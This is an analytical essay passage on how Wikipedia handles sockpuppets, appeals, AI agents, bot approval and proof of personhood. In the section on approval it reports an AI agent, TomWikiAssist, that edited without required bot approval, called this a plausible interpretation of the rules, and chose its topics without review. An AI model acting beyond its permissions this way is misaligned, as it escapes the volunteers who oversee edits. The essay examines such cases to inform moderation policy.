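| Guilty people who get a second chance | 1 | 11 |
| Share of appeals that succeed | 11% | 11% |
| Share of blocks that are mistaken | 10% | 0.5% |

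The success rate is the same in both, although mistakes are twenty times as common in the first.

*AppealMod* (2023), a study of appeals to human moderators outside Wikipedia, reports that they granted 90 of 880 appeals, or about 10%. This doesn't show that the moderators were wrong in a tenth of their decisions, or that Wikipedia's checkusers are about as accurate as those moderators.

The archives of sockpuppet cases can't show an error rate because they record what volunteers decided, not who ran the accounts. If an administrator wrongly blocks an editor as the marketing manager's sockpuppet, the archive lists her as one. Someone who rereads the case will find the same similarities that misled the administrator, and a detection program tested against the archive will be scored as correct if it flags her.

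Researchers would need cases in which they already knew which accounts belonged to the same person. They could recruit some people to run two accounts each and others to run one, mix the edit histories together, and ask experienced investigators to find the pairs. With consent from everyone involved, no innocent person would have to lose an account. The test would be easier than real investigations if the recruits tried less hard to hide than a determined operator would.

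According to Wikipedia's index of arbitration motions, editors have had to appeal most CheckUser blocks on the site itself since February 2024. The Arbitration Committee may still hear an appeal if there are compelling reasons for privacy or if checkusers disagree about the technical evidence. The change makes more of the process public, but future appeals will be harder to count because the committee's totals no longer cover most of them.

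### When several accounts count as one

The Arbitration Committee's 2005 ruling avoids some of this uncertainty by letting editors treat similar accounts as one user when they can't tell how many people are behind them. Otherwise, the marketing manager could escape all consequences by claiming that two colleagues had written the comments.

A milder version applies to people known to be separate. Under the sockpuppetry policy, closely connected editors with the same objectives should disclose the connection when they edit the same articles or support each other in a dispute. They must follow limits on repeated reverts as if they shared one account. In 2023 the committee applied this rule to two administrators, Mark Ironie and CorbieVreccan, after complaints that one often turned up to support the other. JPxG reports that both gave up their administrator powers, but the motion let them keep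 separate accounts.

AI agents create a case that could hardly have been foreseen when the ruling was made. Suppose a nurse in Leeds and a student in Toronto, who have never met, each ask an agent to look at the deletion discussion. The agents run on the same language model. Both find the newspaper profile of the software firm, decide it justifies an article, and post nearly identical arguments an hour apart.

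Read literally, the ruling would allow editors to treat the nurse and the student as one user. The rule on closely connected editors would not apply, because the two have no connection. If their accounts were new and had done nothing else, another part of the policy might expose them to the same sanctions as the marketing manager, whose behaviour they had apparently joined in.

Whether this is fair depends on what "treating them as one" involves. If the administrator closing the discussion gives the repeated argument no extra weight, the two lose very little, since a second copy of an argument adds nothing new. The two agents may not have judged independently anyway, since a flaw in the model could have misled both. A standard formula from statistics estimates how many independent opinions a group is worth:

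independent opinions = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

Here *n* is the number of opinions and *r* is the correlation between their errors, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. If *r* were 0.6, two agents would count as 1.25 independent opinions, and ten would count as only about 1.6. The real value of *r* is unknown and would vary with the question. It would be lower if the nurse and the student had reached their own opinions first and used the agents only for wording.

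Blocking the two editors as sockpuppets would be unjust, because neither deceived anyone about how many people were involved. Even a shared limit on reverts would be unfair unless somebody told them about it, because the student can't otherwise know that a stranger in Leeds has already used up the reverts.

The ruling is limited to resolving disputes. It is safest to use it to decide how much weight comments deserve, not as proof of who wrote them.

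Volunteers could sometimes test whether accounts resemble each other because they are coordinated or only because they use the same model. If volunteers suspect a particular model, they can give it the same discussion in several fresh sessions. If it keeps producing the accounts' argument, the resemblance is weak evidence of coordination. A shared model would be a much poorer explanation if both accounts had cited the obscure trade magazine before Tarn62 mentioned it.

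### Good faith, reputation and deterrence

Assuming good faith partly means predicting that most people who edit Wikipedia want to improve it. A study of newcomers by Halfaker and colleagues found that about 80% meant well. If 800 of 1,000 new accounts belong to well-meaning people and one dishonest operator opens another 1,000, the share belonging to well-meaning people falls to 40%, although the other newcomers are as honest as before.

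Assuming good faith is easier to justify when a contribution took someone effort. A beginner who spends an evening on a clumsy paragraph probably cares about the subject, and an experienced editor who spends ten minutes explaining the problem may gain a colleague. An agent can produce the same paragraph in seconds and then ask polite questions for as long as anyone will answer. Volunteers can still be courteous to it, but they can reasonably ask for a passage from the source before continuing the discussion.

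Volunteer communities shouldn't presume that everyone who uses an agent is acting in bad faith. The nurse and the student meant well. Detectors may also mistake the writing of second-language speakers for a machine's.

Reputation depends on the same person controlling an account from year to year. An editor who has been careful for five years will probably be careful tomorrow, but an agent's operator can replace its model or rewrite its instructions overnight while the account keeps its name and its thousands of good edits. Wikipedia already has a related rule against shared accounts, because an account is supposed to represent one individual.

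Bot approval is a better way to handle agents, since volunteers approve a bot for a particular task and don't have to trust its character. Permission to fix broken links, for example, doesn't allow a bot to vote. Volunteers might also want a new trial when an agent's model changes, because the earlier results would be from a different system.

A block deters people who value their accounts. An editor of ten years could lose her reputation and contact with people she knows. The marketing manager can spend $38.75, at the prices estimated earlier, to replace a month-old persona that has fifty edits and its own internet connection. An 80% chance of losing it would cost him about $31 on average, which hardly matters if a surviving article is worth thousands to his firm. Short blocks deter an agent even less, because it can wait, but they give volunteers time to find out what it is doing.

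To deter the operator, sanctions therefore have to affect him directly. Blocking his main account, removing the article or publicly linking the edits to his firm would hurt him more than losing the Tarn62 account. But privacy rules limit how volunteers can make that link, and a mistake would harm someone who had nothing to do with the accounts.

Other norms need less adjustment. A diff shows what an account changed, whether a person or an AI agent made the edit, and another volunteer can check it. Giving reasons still matters because an honest operator needs to know what to fix.

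Appeals processes designed for human editors can also work for AI agents if the appeal comes from someone who can change how the agent behaves. A language model can write a convincing apology and promise not to repeat the mistake, but that promise is unreliable because its operator can later change its instructions. The operator can explain what went wrong, describe the fix and accept responsibility if it fails.

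Agents could also flood the appeals process, as Wikipedia sets no fixed limit on requests. *AppealMod* tested a process that required more effort from people, who had to complete a form before moderators dealt with their appeals. Moderators granted 42 appeals with this process and 48 without it, and people with a better chance of success were more likely to complete the form. The process works because people with weak cases tend to give up, but an agent would complete the form every time.

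### Judging the edits

Some editors would rather judge an account by its contributions than by what kind of author is behind it, which avoids accusations based on style. A corrected comma improves a sentence whether a person or a program made the edit, and a claim that cites a magazine nobody can find should be removed in either case.

Like source checking, it doesn't help much with votes, and it leaves volunteers to check everything an agent produces.

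### Approval and a responsible operator

Requiring disclosure makes someone answerable for a bot's edits. Wikipedia treats those edits as the operator's own, so an administrator who blocks the operator may also block the bot.

IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* reports that TomWikiAssist was blocked because it lacked bot approval. The agent admitted that it had not applied and called going ahead anyway a plausible interpretation of the rules. It also told editors that it chose its own topics and that nobody reviewed its individual edits beforehand. An approval group would find such an agent hard to assess, because a trial of fifty edits on one subject wouldn't show what it might choose to write about next.

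Bot approval also largely avoids the accountability problem that The Wikipedian saw when the agent named its supposed operator. Volunteers need someone who will answer questions and stop the agent, and that person can do both from another Wikipedia account without giving a legal name.

When administrators block a malfunctioning bot, they should normally turn off the automatic block on its IP address, so that they don't also block its operator or unrelated bots. They normally leave it on for a deceptive account. If an AI agent in a data centre runs that account, the automatic block could shut out other customers who use the same address.

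Other volunteer communities have found that operators don't always think the rules apply to them. Libera.Chat, a network of online chat channels, describes this problem in its *Monthly General Meeting, July 2026* (2026). Bots there need permission from the people who run a channel before joining it, and staff assume that a language model may take any action its software allows. People kept bringing in agents anyway, and several sent emails suggesting they thought their software was exempt. Clearer rules might persuade these operators, but not the marketing manager, because disclosure would defeat the purpose of having three accounts.

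### Proof of personhood and the need for anonymity

A stricter approach would require every account holder to prove they are a real person. In a typical design for proof of personhood, an issuer checks that someone is a distinct human and gives them one digital credential. That person can then use cryptography to show a website that they hold a valid credential without revealing their name. This is stronger than hCaptcha, which doesn't stop one person from opening ten accounts.

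To enforce a limit of one account per person, Wikipedia has to recognise a credential it has seen before. One method gives each person a code that is always the same on Wikipedia but different on every other site. If the marketing manager tried to register Tarn62 after Harbourlight, his code would match the one already used for Harbourlight. But the same code would link an editor's main account to the separate one she is allowed to keep for a subject that could get her into trouble with her family. Wikipedia would have to abolish such accounts or trust somebody to keep the links secret.

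Even a perfect credential wouldn't show who was typing. The marketing manager could prove that he was human and then let an agent use the account. He could also borrow credentials from two colleagues and cast three votes again. Requiring credentials would do far less to prevent three personas than a hundred. Obtaining a hundred would become much harder because he would need that many people, any of whom might reveal the scheme.

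People who edit under repressive governments have the most to lose. They may have to get the credential from a government-controlled office, which could refuse dissidents, and applying could itself attract attention. Even if the cryptography hides an editor's name from Wikipedia, a government may be able to seize the issuer's records or force the editor to unlock a phone.

In 2020 The Signpost published a warning from the Wikimedia Foundation that China's national security law in Hong Kong could limit Wikipedia users' privacy. World Politics Review's *Wikipedia's Feel-Good Story Has a Darker Side* describes how Wikimedia secretly removed some editors because of threats of extortion and a real risk of physical harm to others. Accused editors normally deserve a public explanation, but giving one can endanger other people in the community.

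Wikipedia's treatment of Tor gives some idea of what a community loses when it sets up a strict barrier. Tor hides a user's location by passing traffic through several computers, which makes it useful to both dissidents and sockpuppet operators. *Are anonymity-seekers just like everybody else?* (2019), a study of edits made through Tor, explains that Wikipedia began using software to block the network automatically in 2008. The study found only 562 edits from Tor users after 2013, but nobody can tell how many good edits the block prevented.

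Some blocked users asked for help. *A Forensic Qualitative Analysis of Contributions to Wikipedia from Anonymity Seeking Users* (2019), a study of what Tor users wrote, describes one who appealed in Chinese in January 2008, asking "What did I do wrong?" The address they were using had been blocked for more than two months, and the researchers found no sign that anyone on English Wikipedia had understood the question.

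Techdirt's *What 20 Million Bans Reveal About The Stress On Wikipedia’s Volunteers* reports that a bot that blocks proxies has made more blocks than any other account in Wikipedia's history. The article predicts that AI agents will lead to more proxy blocking, which it says occasionally stops people acting in good faith.

*I co-founded Wikipedia, but an anonymous mob runs the show* (Sanger, 2026) argues that a small clique controls the site, that money changes hands, and that the public should learn who is in charge. Sanger's concern about power is reasonable, because someone blocked by an anonymous administrator cannot tell whether that administrator has a personal interest in the subject. But publishing names reveals much more than proof of personhood requires, and would expose volunteers to retaliation from the people they block.

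The Wikimedia Foundation has asked AI companies to make their agents identifiable. This would at least let human editors stay anonymous, but it depends on operators being willing to label their agents.

Wikipedia could also make proof of personhood optional and give verified accounts more weight in disputed votes. An editor in Hong Kong could still correct an article without a credential. But if most other participants had one, the administrator closing a discussion might discount her opinion along with those of the marketing manager's unverified personas, and she could not safely explain why she had no credential.
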